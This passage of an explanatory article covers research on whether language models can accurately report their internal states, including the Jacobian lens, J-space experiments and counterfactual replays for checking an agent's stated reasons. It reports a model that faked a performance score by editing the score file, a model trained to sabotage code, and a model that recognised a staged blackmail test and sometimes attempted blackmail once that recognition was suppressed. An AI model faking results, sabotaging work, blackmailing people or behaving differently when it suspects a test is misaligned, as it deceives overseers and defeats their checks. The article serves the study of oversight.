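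Injection could also help with training, because researchers know the correct report in advance. OpenAI's confession training has no comparable set of correct answers about a model's reasons. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to report injected concepts, and the model correctly identified some that hadn't appeared in its training. But a model that can detect an artificial pattern may still be unable to identify which of many ordinary patterns caused a decision.

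### Representations a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) suggests why some self-reports are accurate and others aren't. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the parts of a model's activity that it can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes to the activations at one layer affect the words the model may produce later.

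For each layer, the researchers averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts and many positions in the text. The result is a matrix J, which translates that layer's activations *h* into an estimate of their effect on the last layer. The model's own output matrix W then turns the estimate into a score for every word:

```
scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))
```

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, as the model normally does before producing a word. The highest-scoring words are those the activations make the model most inclined to say, immediately or later. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activity that a few such words can describe.

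In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, the model said that it had thought of rugby. This showed that the pattern helped to produce the report rather than merely accompanying it.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether any other representation of the concept would work as well. They split each concept's pattern into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the pattern, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Swapping the pure lens patterns, as in the soccer example, succeeded in 88% of trials.

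Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude read a passage in Spanish and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then answered French when asked to name the language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. This is good evidence that models have causally grounded access to some of their internal states. The paper also shows that this access is limited, because the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity.

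The model's report about the language and its ability to continue the passage evidently relied on different representations. Likewise, an agent explaining why it dropped method B could accurately report something in its network that had little to do with the decision. The parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for addition may be another example of processing that a model can't report, although that study used a different method and an older model.

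### Independent checks on a stated reason

The Jacobian lens can also reveal things that a model doesn't report. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the score file instead of improving the system. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible.

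A record of changes to the file would have been enough to expose the edit. The lens adds evidence that the edit was deliberate, but the words it shows need interpretation, since "manipulation" can also describe ordinary work with data. The evidence is more convincing in another test, where the lens showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" in a model that Anthropic had trained to sabotage code. It showed nothing similar in an unmodified model given the same request.

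An overseer relying on such readings would have to know how often they appear in honest work and how often they are absent in dishonest work. Individual cases can't supply these rates, particularly when researchers already know what they are looking for. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. Its basic form covers only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network, so an overseer can't treat the absence of a suspicious word as evidence of honesty. The lens also requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, does reproduce a small example on an open model.

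Without that access, the overseer can still test a reason by repeating the decision under different conditions. This takes much less computation than repeating the experiments. The group would restore the agent's conversation and files to the point just before it dropped method B, change one fact and let it decide again. With 50 attempts under each condition, the results might look like this:

| Information given to the agent | Times it drops method B |
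|---|---|
| The original results | 46 of 50 |
| Method B's training is stable | 44 of 50 |
| Method B is as fast as method C | 9 of 50 |

These invented results would suggest that the agent dropped method B because it was slow. If neither change alone had made a difference, the group would have to make both changes together, since either problem alone might have been enough for the agent to drop the method. The group would also need to repeat the test, because random sampling may change the agent's choice from one run to the next.

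Repeating the decision shows how the model tends to behave in that situation, which may not be how it behaved in the original run. If the provider saved the random seed and the other conditions for an exact replay, the group could first reproduce the original decision and then change one fact. The edited files have to be believable, because an agent that recognises altered results as a test might decide differently than it would in real work. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a staged scenario about blackmail, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model didn't attempt blackmail, but it sometimes did after the researchers suppressed these patterns.

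The group also has to think of the right facts to change. If the agent dropped method B because of a phrase in its instructions, varying the speed and stability of training would not reveal that.
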